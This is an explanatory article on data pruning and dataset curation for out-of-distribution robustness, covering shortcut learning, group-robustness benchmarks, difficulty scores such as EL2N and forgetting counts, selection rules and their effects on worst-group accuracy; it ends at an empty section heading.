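# Data pruning and dataset curation for out-of-distribution robustness in deep learning

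## Distribution shift, shortcuts and how robustness is measured

Data pruning means removing examples from a training set before training the final model. Researchers often call the remaining subset a coreset. Most work on pruning has aimed to save computation, because large datasets contain many near-duplicates that a model can often do without while losing little accuracy. But the choice of which examples to remove also affects which patterns the model learns, and that effect can go unnoticed until someone tests the model on data that differs from its training set. This difference is a distribution shift, and accuracy on the shifted data is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

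Pruning is closely related to reweighting, augmentation and dataset distillation. Reweighting keeps every example but gives some more weight in the loss or samples them more often. Augmentation adds altered copies of examples, such as mirrored or recoloured photographs. Dataset distillation replaces the real examples with a much smaller set of artificial ones, optimised so that training on them gives roughly the same model.

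### Why ordinary training picks up shortcuts

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_{\theta}(x_i), y_i)$$

Here x_i is an input, y_i is its correct label, and the loss ℓ grows as the model's prediction f_θ(x_i) moves away from that label. The model can lower the average loss by using any feature that helps predict the label in this dataset, including one that only happens to correlate with the label there.

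Waterbirds is an image dataset built to induce shortcut learning. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and the rest have the opposite background. The bird's shape is a core feature because it defines the class and stays predictive on any background. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it. A model that relies on the background instead of the shape has learned a shortcut.

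The background alone is enough to label 95% of the training images correctly, and a large network can reduce its loss on the other 5% by memorising them instead of learning the shape of the bird. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an artificial two-class problem. Each input had a core feature perfectly correlated with the class, a spurious feature with a correlation of 0.8 but four times the scale, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The core feature alone would have separated the classes almost without error. ERM nonetheless produced a model that classified the typical examples by the spurious feature, which is faster to learn because of its larger scale, and used the noise to memorise the atypical ones, which does not help it classify new examples.

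Real networks behave much the same way. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly, including the waterbirds on land. On test images it scored 97.3% on average, but only 60.0% on the bird-and-background combination where it did worst. A network can therefore rely on a shortcut even when its training accuracy and average test accuracy are high.

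### Two kinds of shift and their benchmarks

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, treats all data as a mixture of domains, each with its own weight. In a subpopulation shift, the test data come from the same domains as the training data, but the weights change. For example, a model trained on Waterbirds can fail on waterbirds photographed in forests, which are rare in its training data. In domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from training. The same model can fail on a pencil sketch of a waterbird, as can a tumour detector trained on slides from a few hospitals when it is used in another. The distinction can blur, since a domain may be present in training but extremely rare.

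Pruning acts directly on a subpopulation shift, because deleting examples changes the proportions of the subpopulations in the training set. It cannot add a sketch to a training set that holds only photographs, so any gain on sketches has to come indirectly, through greater reliance on features that sketches and photographs share. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a similar divide among training methods in general when they compared 20 of them on 12 datasets in *Change is Hard*. There were consistent gains over ERM where a spurious correlation or class imbalance dominated, and none where the test set contained attributes missing from training.

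Researchers usually test robustness to changed proportions on four datasets. Each dataset is divided into groups, and each group contains all the examples that share one class and one value of the spurious feature. The sizes below are for the training sets, and the CivilComments sizes come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023).

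| Benchmark | Task | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word |
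| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments without such a mention |

CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, in which blond women outnumber blond men by about 16 to one. The task in MultiNLI is to classify how two sentences relate. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences tended to use words such as "never" and "nobody" for contradictions, so about three quarters of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, although only 7% of all pairs contain one. CivilComments consists of comments from online forums, and 58% of the toxic comments mention a gender, religion, race or sexual orientation, compared with 38% of the others. It has two versions, one with four groups based on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any such identity, and another that keeps the eight identity categories separate. Scores on the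 two versions are not comparable.

To test robustness to new kinds of input, researchers usually train models on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and test them on images gathered in some other way. ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these shifts. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built it by repeating the original collection process as closely as possible. Accuracy still dropped noticeably, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) counts ImageNet-V2 as in-distribution, so a gain on it is weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on a shortcut.

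The other sets depart further from the training photographs. ImageNet-Sketch, introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 of the classes, including paintings, origami, embroidery and toys. Such images are scarce in the training data because the original ImageNet labellers were told to accept only photographs, as *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) points out. ObjectNet varies context rather than style. Crowd workers photographed everyday objects at home, with background, rotation and viewpoint randomised so that models can't use them to guess the object. *Complementary datasets to COCO* (2022) gives its size as 50,000 images in 313 categories. When ObjectNet appeared in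 2019, the models of that year performed 40–45% worse on it than on other benchmarks.

### Average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and spurious misclassifications

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. Average accuracy is computed over all test examples, so it can hide poor accuracy on a small group. Suppose a model classifies every bird correctly except waterbirds on land, which it always labels as landbirds. In data with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, it would make 56 errors in 4,795 images, giving an average accuracy of 98.8% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

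Sagawa and colleagues gave each class equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the test set, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. Waterbirds on land therefore make up 642 of its 5,794 images, and the same model's unweighted average accuracy would be 88.9%. To correct for the changed proportions, they weight the accuracy on each group by its share of the training set, and most later papers do the same. Under this convention, a model that stops using the background can lose average accuracy while its worst group improves, because the background is informative about the class in the training proportions.

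Groups also differ in which way the spurious feature points. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, compare how often a feature value a occurs within a class y with how often it occurs overall:

$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

Examples are bias-aligning if this ratio exceeds 1 and bias-conflicting if it is below 1. Water appears behind 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all training birds, which gives a ratio of 3.67. This is the highest ratio in Waterbirds, and Dharmasiri and colleagues use a dataset's highest ratio as its bias level. The same calculation on a pruned subset shows whether pruning has strengthened or weakened the correlation, but not how a model trained on that subset will perform.

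Worst-group accuracy has weaknesses of its own. The smallest group may contain few test images. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so each one changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Worst-group accuracy also measures only the share of a group that the model classifies correctly, not precision, which is the share of the model's positive predictions that are right. Across the models that Yang and colleagues trained, higher worst-group accuracy went with lower precision on the worst class. For a system that reads chest X-rays, this could mean more false alarms, which worst-group accuracy alone would not reveal.

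When there are many classes, a group may score badly because the model follows a spurious feature, or because the class is hard to learn or has too few examples. Worst-group accuracy does not distinguish these causes. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) therefore uses a spurious misclassification rate, which is the percentage of one class's test examples that contain another class's spurious feature and that the model assigns to that other class. In Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong contextual cues, photographs of dog sleds and of skis both tend to show snow, trees and people, so the rate is the share of dog sleds labelled as skis. A dog sled mistaken for a class whose images don't usually show snow does not count, because snow would not explain the error.

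### What a method knows about the groups

Computing worst-group accuracy takes group labels, and somebody has to supply them. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, distinguish three levels of information:

- Group labels for both the training and the validation data. A pruning method can then count the groups and remove examples from the large ones directly.
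- Group labels for the validation data only. This is far cheaper, because the validation set is usually much smaller, and it allows a method to check its effect on each group.
- No group labels at all. The method has to guess which examples belong together, or do without groups entirely.

Without group labels, the problem has no general solution. If a classifier makes any mistakes, some division of the data puts them in a group of their own, and its worst-group accuracy on that division is zero. In practice, people care about groups with some coherence, such as women or birds in forests, and Jain and colleagues argue that this structure makes progress possible. Which groups matter is still an assumption that the data alone cannot confirm.

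Group labels for the validation set are surprisingly useful. Nearly every method has settings to choose, including when to stop training, and a developer with these labels can pick the version that does best on the worst group. When Idrissi and colleagues withheld the labels and chose by average validation accuracy, the worst-group accuracy of ERM fell by an average of 15.6 points across the four group benchmarks. Much of this loss seems avoidable without group labels. Yang and colleagues chose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which requires only class labels. Across six datasets, this came within 1.8 points of the best possible choice on average, while choosing by overall accuracy fell 15.0 points short.

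In Waterbirds, the validation and test sets have balanced backgrounds within each class, unlike an ordinary held-out sample. LaBonte and colleagues note that a method that trains on part of this validation set can benefit from the balance without doing any balancing itself. Two methods may therefore both be listed as using validation labels even though they benefited from the validation set in rather different ways.

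### Why baselines do not travel between papers

All this makes the ERM baseline (the score from ordinary training, against which papers measure their gains) surprisingly unstable. The table shows the baseline's worst-group accuracy in five papers.

| Paper | Waterbirds | CelebA (hair colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% |
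| Yang and colleagues, no group labels | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Mulchandani and Kim | 74.8% | not tested on this task |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, yet their Waterbirds figures differ by 25 points, so the choice of network does not explain the spread. Tuning probably explains much of it. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. Even within the paper by Sagawa and colleagues, the ERM figure for Waterbirds ranges from 6.7% after one pass through the data to 63.7% after a search over settings. Pretraining also matters. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently with larger and more varied pretraining data, so figures from a ResNet-50 are a poor guide to what current models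 would score.

A pruning method that reached 80% on Waterbirds would be 22 points above Jain and colleagues' baseline but more than five points below Idrissi and colleagues' baseline. Gains are comparable only within a paper, where the pruned and unpruned models have had the same training and tuning.

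## How pruning methods score and select examples

Most pruning methods follow the same procedure:

1. Train a preliminary model on the full training set, or take a model that already exists.
2. Use that model to give every example a difficulty score, a number saying how hard the example is to learn.
3. Apply a selection rule to the scores, such as keeping the highest-scoring half.
4. Train the final model from scratch on the examples that remain.

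The first two steps take computation too, so the benchmark *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (2026) records selection time as well as training time and accuracy. Pruning saves the most when one set of scores can be reused for many later models, which works fairly well on small image datasets. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) scored CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with a network that takes two hours to train. They used those scores to prune the data for a larger network that takes eight hours, and it did nearly as well without 30% of the examples.

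### Scores from the model's errors

GraNd, short for gradient norm, measures how strongly an example pulls on the model's parameters in one training step. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as the expected length of the loss gradient on that example at step t:

$$\text{GraNd}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell(f_{\theta_t}(x), y) \big\|_2$$

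The expectation is over the randomness of training, and they estimated it by averaging ten runs from different starting points. They also proved a limit on how much leaving an example out of a step can change the rate at which the loss on any other example falls. The limit is a constant times the length of the omitted example's gradient. An example with a small gradient can therefore have only a small effect at that point in training. An example with a large gradient may also have little effect, because the gradients of different examples can cancel out.

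EL2N (error L2 norm) is a simpler approximation that needs only the model's predicted probabilities p and the label. The label y is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class:

$$\text{EL2N}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| p_t(x) - y \big\|_2$$

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct, so y = (1, 0, 0). A prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) differs from the label by (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which has length √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.37. A prediction of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) is confidently wrong and gives √(0.81 + 0.64 + 0.01) = 1.21. The highest possible score is √2, or about 1.41, when the model puts all its probability on one wrong class.

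The approximation works because, under the usual cross-entropy loss, p − y is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw outputs. The full gradient also depends on how those outputs respond to the parameters, but Paul and colleagues found that this made little difference after a few epochs (passes through the data). Using EL2N scores from that early stage, they removed half of CIFAR-10 and slightly improved test accuracy. Scores taken after the network has memorised its training set don't work, because nearly all of them are close to zero. Scores from before any training don't work either. The first version of the paper reported that GraNd did well before training, but that result came from a software bug, and the corrected version withdraws it.

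Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are and ignores the label:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy is 0.80 for the first prediction above and 0.64 for the second, so the confidently wrong prediction counts as the *easier* one. A pruning method that keeps high-entropy examples keeps those with uncertain predictions, which are not always the ones the model misclassifies.

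### Scores from the course of training

Toneva and colleagues score each example by its number of forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when the model classifies an example correctly and then misclassifies it the next time it comes up in training. An example that the model never learns counts as forgotten infinitely often. In CIFAR-10, the network never forgot 31.3% of the examples in any of five runs. In MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the share was 91.7%. The counts were fairly stable from run to run, with an average correlation of 89%.

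Dynamic uncertainty also follows examples through training, but it tracks the probability of the labelled class instead of whether the model is right or wrong. He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, take the standard deviation of this probability over a window of J consecutive epochs:

$$U_k(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}\big(p_{k+j}(y \mid x) - \bar{p}_k\big)^2}$$

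Here p̄_k is the mean probability within the window that starts at epoch k. The final score is the average of U_k over all windows, with J = 10 in the experiments, and the method keeps the highest-scoring examples. For an easy example, the probability soon settles near 1. For many mislabelled examples, it stays near 0 because the model keeps predicting what the image really shows. Neither kind fluctuates much, so the method removes both. The hard images it discarded from ImageNet included a cowboy boot labelled "buckle", with only a small buckle in view. After a quarter of ImageNet was removed, a Swin Transformer, an image network, reached 79.54% accuracy, against 79.58% when trained on the full set.

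### Scores from embeddings

An embedding is the list of numbers that a trained network computes for an input, and similar inputs tend to get similar lists. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, scored ImageNet images without any labels. They computed embeddings with a network that was also trained without labels, grouped them into clusters, and measured each image's distance to the nearest cluster centre. A variant uses class labels to average the embeddings of each class, then measures each image's distance to the average for its own class. Dharmasiri and colleagues call these two scores SelfSup and SupProto.

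Under both scores, images that resemble many others are easy and outliers are hard. Sorscher and colleagues could drop about 20% of ImageNet using either score with hardly any loss in performance. The number of clusters made little difference, even when it was ten times larger or smaller than the number of classes.

### Selection rules

A score only ranks the examples. Dharmasiri and colleagues compare the main rules for turning a ranking into a subset:

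- Difficult: keep the highest-scoring examples.
- Easy: keep the lowest-scoring examples.
- Median: keep the examples closest to the median score.
- Stratified: sort the examples into 50 bins by score and draw at random from each bin.
- Random: ignore the scores and draw from the whole dataset.

Random pruning is the baseline that a score has to beat to be worth computing. Many experiments use quotas for each class, because selecting by score alone can leave some classes with very few examples.

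No selection rule works best in every setting. Du, Song and colleagues (2025) compared methods on language tasks in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* and found that keeping difficult examples worked well when the kept fraction was large. However, methods meant to pick difficult examples could select drastically different ones. Some picked examples that the model classified correctly and that lay far from its decision boundary, which most researchers would call easy. The information used to score examples also mattered more than the selection algorithm. Two algorithms using the same information, such as training gradients, chose more similar subsets than one algorithm using two kinds of information.

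### What a high score can mean

EL2N depends only on a model's prediction and the label, so it can give useful and mislabelled examples the same score. Suppose a preliminary model gives each of three Waterbirds photographs, all labelled "waterbird", a 10% probability of being a waterbird and 90% of being a landbird. The first shows a waterbird on land, which is rare in the training set. The second shows a waterbird too blurred for a person to identify easily, and the third shows a landbird with the wrong label. All three have an EL2N score of √(0.81 + 0.81) = 1.27, so no threshold can keep the rare example, which is useful for learning the bird's shape, and remove the mislabelled one.

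Real datasets contain the same mixture. The images that Toneva and colleagues' network forgot most often had uncommon features or were ambiguous, such as a truck against a brown background. When they randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the relabeled examples were among the most forgotten, and all of them were forgettable. Paul and colleagues' highest-scoring examples included outliers, odd angles, unusual backgrounds and wrong labels.

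Paul and colleagues tested whether the hardest examples help by sorting CIFAR-10 by EL2N score and training on a window containing 40% of the data, which they moved from easy to hard. Accuracy rose until the window reached the highest scores. The best window left out about 500 of the hardest examples, and it left out more when they randomised 10% of the labels. They therefore suggest keeping examples within a range of scores and using validation data to choose its limits.

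More training can help distinguish the causes of a high score. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) studies models that first learn one part of the data perfectly and then continue training only on another part. For a simplified linear model, the paper proves that the model forgets mislabelled examples from the first part much faster than rare ones, and does not forget complex ones at all. The proof assumes that the second part contains no rare or mislabelled examples, which would be hard to guarantee in practice.

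### Keep hard examples when data are plentiful, easy ones when they are scarce

Even without wrong labels, keeping the hardest examples isn't always best. Sorscher and colleagues showed this with a perceptron, a simple linear classifier. In their model, a "teacher" perceptron with weights T labels each random input x by the sign of T·x. A preliminary perceptron with weights J then gives every example a margin:

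$$m = y\,(J \cdot x)$$

An example with a small margin lies close to the decision boundary and is hard, while one with a large margin is easy. Finally, a "student" perceptron trains on the chosen fraction of the examples. Which examples are best to keep depends on how many examples the original dataset has per input dimension. Keeping the hardest examples beat random pruning when this number was large, but did worse than random pruning when it was small, and keeping the easiest was then the better choice.

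Whether easy or hard examples are more useful depends on how much data the student has. Each input has a component along the teacher's weights, which determines the label, and components in other directions, which are noise. The useful component is small in hard examples, so a student trained on only a few of them mostly fits the noise. Even a few easy examples, where that component is large, give the student weights that point in roughly the right direction. After that, the student already classifies most easy examples correctly and learns little from more of them, but hard examples, which lie near the decision boundary, can still correct small errors in its weights.

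Sorscher and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on subsets of CIFAR-10 chosen by EL2N. The best rule switched from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones in much the same way. They suggest that earlier work missed the switch because it started from large datasets.

In the same model, the perceptron's error falls in proportion to one over the number of randomly chosen examples, so halving the error takes twice as much data. If a developer instead keeps a smaller and harder fraction of the data as the dataset grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. But this requires a nearly perfect pruning score. If the preliminary model's weights are 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit rises to 46%. Scores on real data are far from perfect. When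 Sorscher and colleagues tested existing scores on ImageNet, only a few let them prune a substantial part of the dataset without losing accuracy.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) extends this kind of theory to an imperfect selector that can also account for whether labels are correct. It derives the conditions under which a small curated set gives lower test error than the full dataset, and its ImageNet experiments agreed with the predictions.

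The advice to keep easy examples when data are scarce can fail because scarce data also produce a poor preliminary model. Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, examined a setting where training the preliminary model uses up part of the labeling budget. With one available example per dimension, selecting easy examples did consistently worse than selecting hard ones. It did better only when they selected with the teacher's true weights. The examples that look easiest to a poor model are the ones that fit its mistaken direction most strongly, and a final model trained on them can inherit the mistake. The rule for scarce data therefore seems safe only with a good preliminary model obtained separately, such as one trained on other data.

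### Why random pruning wins at small kept fractions

Score-based pruning tends to perform poorly when little of the data remains. Paul and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply at extreme levels of pruning, and suspected that keeping only the hardest examples had removed whole subpopulations. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) supports this explanation. By its measure, score-based subsets covered the data distribution less well than random ones. Its own method considers both coverage and importance. With 90% of CIFAR-10 removed, this method's accuracy was 7.04% higher than that of random selection and at least 19.56% higher than that of earlier leading methods, which therefore did much worse than random selection. On larger datasets, the problem can appear at much lower pruning rates. When He and colleagues removed half of ImageNet, random pruning beat forgetting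 counts, entropy, EL2N and the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

In *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, Ayed and Hayou (2023) trace the failure to a distribution shift that pruning itself creates. Let μ be the distribution of the original data and r the kept fraction. As the dataset grows, the average loss on a random subset approaches the expected loss under μ, by the law of large numbers. On a subset chosen by score, it approaches the expected loss under some other distribution ν_r:

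$$\frac{1}{rn}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{kept}} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{\nu_r}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

The final model therefore ends up with the best parameters for ν_r. If none of these are also best for μ, the model will make avoidable errors however large the original dataset was. Random pruning does not have this problem. Ayed and Hayou conclude that score-based pruning is generally unsuitable when 30% or less of the data is kept.

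The exponential gains in the perceptron model are consistent with this because that model is a special case. The teacher classifies every example correctly, so the teacher's weights remain optimal on any subset, however skewed. With noisy labels, or a model too simple to fit the true pattern, a skewed subset can change which parameters are optimal.

Ayed and Hayou propose filling most of the data budget with high-scoring examples and the rest with random ones that correct the shift. A split of 90% to 10% fixed GraNd in a small logistic regression problem, and the approach showed promise on image classification. They do not claim that it reliably beats random pruning.

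Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, used EL2N scores and forgetting counts to prune training sets until almost no data remained. They could remove about 90% of MNIST and 40% of CIFAR-10 with negligible loss. At those levels, however, pruning by score was only about two percentage points better than random pruning on CIFAR-10, and less than that on MNIST. At the most extreme levels, random pruning did better than pruning by score in either order.

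The value of an example can depend on which others remain. Suppose a dataset has ten nearly identical photographs of a red truck. Removing nine of them loses little information, but removing all ten leaves the model with no example of a red truck. A difficulty score computed once on the full dataset is low for all ten, so a rule that removes the easiest examples first will eventually remove every one. Random pruning will probably keep one or two until much more of the dataset has been removed.

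### Pruning with wrong labels

Wrong labels can ruin a rule that keeps the hardest examples, even when it keeps much of the data. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and those examples all have the highest scores. Keeping the hardest half would leave a training set with 60% wrong labels. Freese and Theunissen tested this by corrupting 30% of the training labels at random. EL2N and forgetting counts both failed badly when used in the usual order, which removes the lowest scores first.

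When they then reversed the order and removed the highest-scoring examples first, accuracy initially rose. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reversed EL2N came close to an ideal ranking that removes every mislabelled example before any correctly labelled one. They acknowledge that this result may be optimistic because real labelling errors are more varied than random ones. They also did not test datasets as large as ImageNet.

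Cui and Lu explain mathematically why removing such examples can help. They took two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, and flipped 20% of the labels. They trained a logistic regression on all the data, discarded every example it misclassified, and trained again on the rest, which lowered the test error. Pruning acts here as regularisation, a restriction that keeps a model from fitting noise, because many of the misclassified points have flipped labels. Earlier theories assumed that the preliminary model was perfect or trained on separate data, whereas Cui and Lu's covers the more realistic case in which the model prunes its own training set.

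The rule helps only if the first model fails to fit the flipped labels. A model flexible enough to memorise them would misclassify no training examples, so the rule would remove none. Cui and Lu also kept the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, fixed throughout, so they leave open whether tuning it could achieve the same gain without discarding data. The rule also discards correctly labelled examples that the first model misclassifies, which in Waterbirds would probably include many of the waterbirds on land.

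## What pruning for efficiency does to robustness

Researchers who prune data to save computation usually check that average accuracy stays high. But worst-group accuracy can fall sharply while average accuracy barely changes, even under random pruning. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained models on random subsets of Waterbirds. When they kept 60% of the data, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 67.3%. When they kept 5%, average accuracy was still 95.3%, but worst-group accuracy was only 44.7%.

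Dharmasiri and colleagues compare five scores (EL2N, entropy, forgetting counts, SelfSup and SupProto) under the difficult, easy, median, stratified and random rules on ten datasets with known spurious features. They also include a group-balanced random subset, which requires group labels, to show what a method with full information could achieve. They kept the classes as equal in size as the data allowed and trained the final models with ERM for the same number of steps regardless of subset size, so smaller subsets did not lead to shorter training.

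### How pruning changes the correlation

UrbanCars-C is a useful example for calculating a dataset's bias level, which is the highest ratio of P(a | y) to P(a), where y is the class and a is the spurious feature. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and the spurious feature is another object in the picture, typical of either the city or the countryside.

| | City object | Country object |
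|---|---|---|
| Urban cars | 3,800 | 200 |
| Country cars | 200 | 3,800 |

City objects appear with 95% of urban cars and 50% of all cars, so the ratio is 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.90. The other matching pair gives the same value, and the two mismatched pairs give 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. The bias level is therefore 1.90. With two classes of equal size, the bias level can't go above 2, and it reaches 2 only when some feature value never occurs in one of the classes.

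When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept 10% of UrbanCars-C, the bias level was 1.92 for a random subset, 1.54 for the examples with the highest EL2N scores (the hardest) and 2.0 for those with the lowest (the easiest). If both kinds of object stay equally common, a level of 1.54 means that 77% of the 800 remaining images are bias-aligning and about 184 are bias-conflicting. The random subset would have about 32 bias-conflicting images and the easiest subset practically none, so keeping easy examples made an already strong correlation nearly perfect.

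Bias levels are comparable only between subsets with the same class proportions. The full Waterbirds training set has a bias level of 3.67, but a random 10% subset with equal classes has 1.87. Almost all of that drop comes from equalising the classes, which makes water backgrounds more common overall. Nearly all the waterbirds are still on water, but the share of water backgrounds among waterbirds is now a smaller multiple of their share in the whole set.

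### Which scores pick out bias-conflicting examples

To test which scores track the spurious feature, Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked the examples by each score and calculated the average precision for bias-conflicting examples. Average precision is high when these examples are concentrated near the top of the ranking. For a random ranking, it roughly equals their share of the dataset.

EL2N and entropy did substantially better than a random ranking on all five datasets in the main comparison. Forgetting counts were less consistent. On Waterbirds they reached 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random ranking, and on UrbanCars-C they reached 13.8%, compared with 5.0%. The gap was smaller on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors, at 35.9% compared with 30.4%.

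Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, explain mathematically why scores based on a model's loss behave like this. Let α be the share of bias-aligning examples, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features. Their condition is

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

When it holds, there is an early period of training in which the expected loss is below log 2 for every bias-aligning example and above log 2 for every bias-conflicting one. A two-class model has a loss of log 2 when it gives each class a probability of one half, so during this period the model favors the wrong class for a waterbird on land, however typical the bird looks. The proof relies on an approximation for very wide networks, so it describes a tendency in real ones.

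The condition also fits the weaker result on MetaShift. In Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so the spurious feature needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. In MetaShift, α is about 0.70, and the spurious feature would have to be roughly 2.5 times as strong.

Embedding scores were much less informative about the spurious feature on realistic data. SupProto's average precision was 5.2% on UrbanCars-C, compared with 5.0% for a random ranking, and 37.3% on CivilComments, compared with 38.2% for a random ranking. It did better on cMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has a usual colour, and to a lesser extent on Waterbirds. The two families of scores were similarly informative on CelebA, MultiNLI and a version of UrbanCars with two spurious features.

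Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that embedding scores are less likely to strengthen a correlation by accident. This seems right on UrbanCars-C, where every selection rule using SelfSup scores left the bias level at 1.92 or 1.93. But on Waterbirds the levels ranged from 1.89 to the maximum of 2.00, so under at least one rule, one of the backgrounds almost never occurred in one of the classes. Keeping the easiest 10% by SelfSup gave a worst-group accuracy of 23.9%, lower than the 29.1% from keeping the easiest 10% by EL2N.

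### Keeping the hardest examples usually helps at 40%

A lower bias level should make a model rely less on the shortcut. The table shows worst-group accuracy after pruning each dataset to 40% of its original size using EL2N scores.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Hardest | Easiest | Random | Group-balanced random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cMNIST | Colour of the digit | 87.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% | 84.4% |
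| Waterbirds | Background | 74.6% | 30.2% | 58.2% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift | Background | 78.5% | 58.6% | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| UrbanCars-C | Nearby object | 54.0% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 61.6% |
| UrbanCars-B | Background | 52.0% | 15.6% | 44.8% | 64.0% |
| UrbanCars-A | Object and background | 23.2% | 7.2% | 16.8% | 50.4% |
| NICO-spurious | Setting, such as grass or rock | 44.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| CivilComments | Mention of an identity | 63.0% | 43.2% | 77.4% | 72.0% |
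| MultiNLI | Negation word | 46.0% | 46.0% | 60.5% | 57.6% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 38.3% | 79.0% | 58.9% | 71.1% |

Models trained on the hardest examples did better than models trained on a random subset on six datasets, equally well on one and worse on three. Models trained on the easiest examples did worse than those trained on a random subset on every dataset except CelebA. On cMNIST, the model trained on the easiest examples had an average accuracy of 98.4% but misclassified every test example in its worst group.

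These figures are noisy. Random pruning on CelebA gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.6% with 10% of the data kept, 58.9% with 40% and 73.3% with 60%, and the extra data is unlikely to have caused the dip at 40%. A difference of a few points on one dataset therefore means little. The reversal on CelebA is harder to dismiss, because keeping the easiest examples worked better than keeping the hardest at all four kept fractions in the tables, from 5% to 60%.

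Part of the reversal at 40% probably comes from the class balancing. CelebA has only about 24,000 blond people, fewer than half of the 65,108 images in the subset, so every blond man is kept whichever rule is used. The subsets differ only in which people with other hair colours they include. If these are the people who look most nearly blond, the model predicts "blond" less often, which lowers accuracy on blond men but raises average accuracy, because most people in the dataset are not blond. Average accuracy was 94.9% with the hardest examples and 88.0% with the easiest. Class balancing can't fully explain the reversal, though, because it remains at 5% and 10%, where the rule also chooses among the blond people.

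The MultiNLI result looks more like an effect of too little data. When 40% of the data was kept, the hardest examples gave an average accuracy of only 61.5%, against 78.8% for a random subset, so the model did poorly overall. When 60% was kept, the hardest examples gave higher worst-group accuracy than a random subset, at 65.3% against 58.0%. CivilComments did not recover in the same way. At 60%, the hardest examples gave slightly higher average accuracy than a random subset, but their worst-group accuracy was 55.4%, against 72.4%.

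### Why very small subsets collapse

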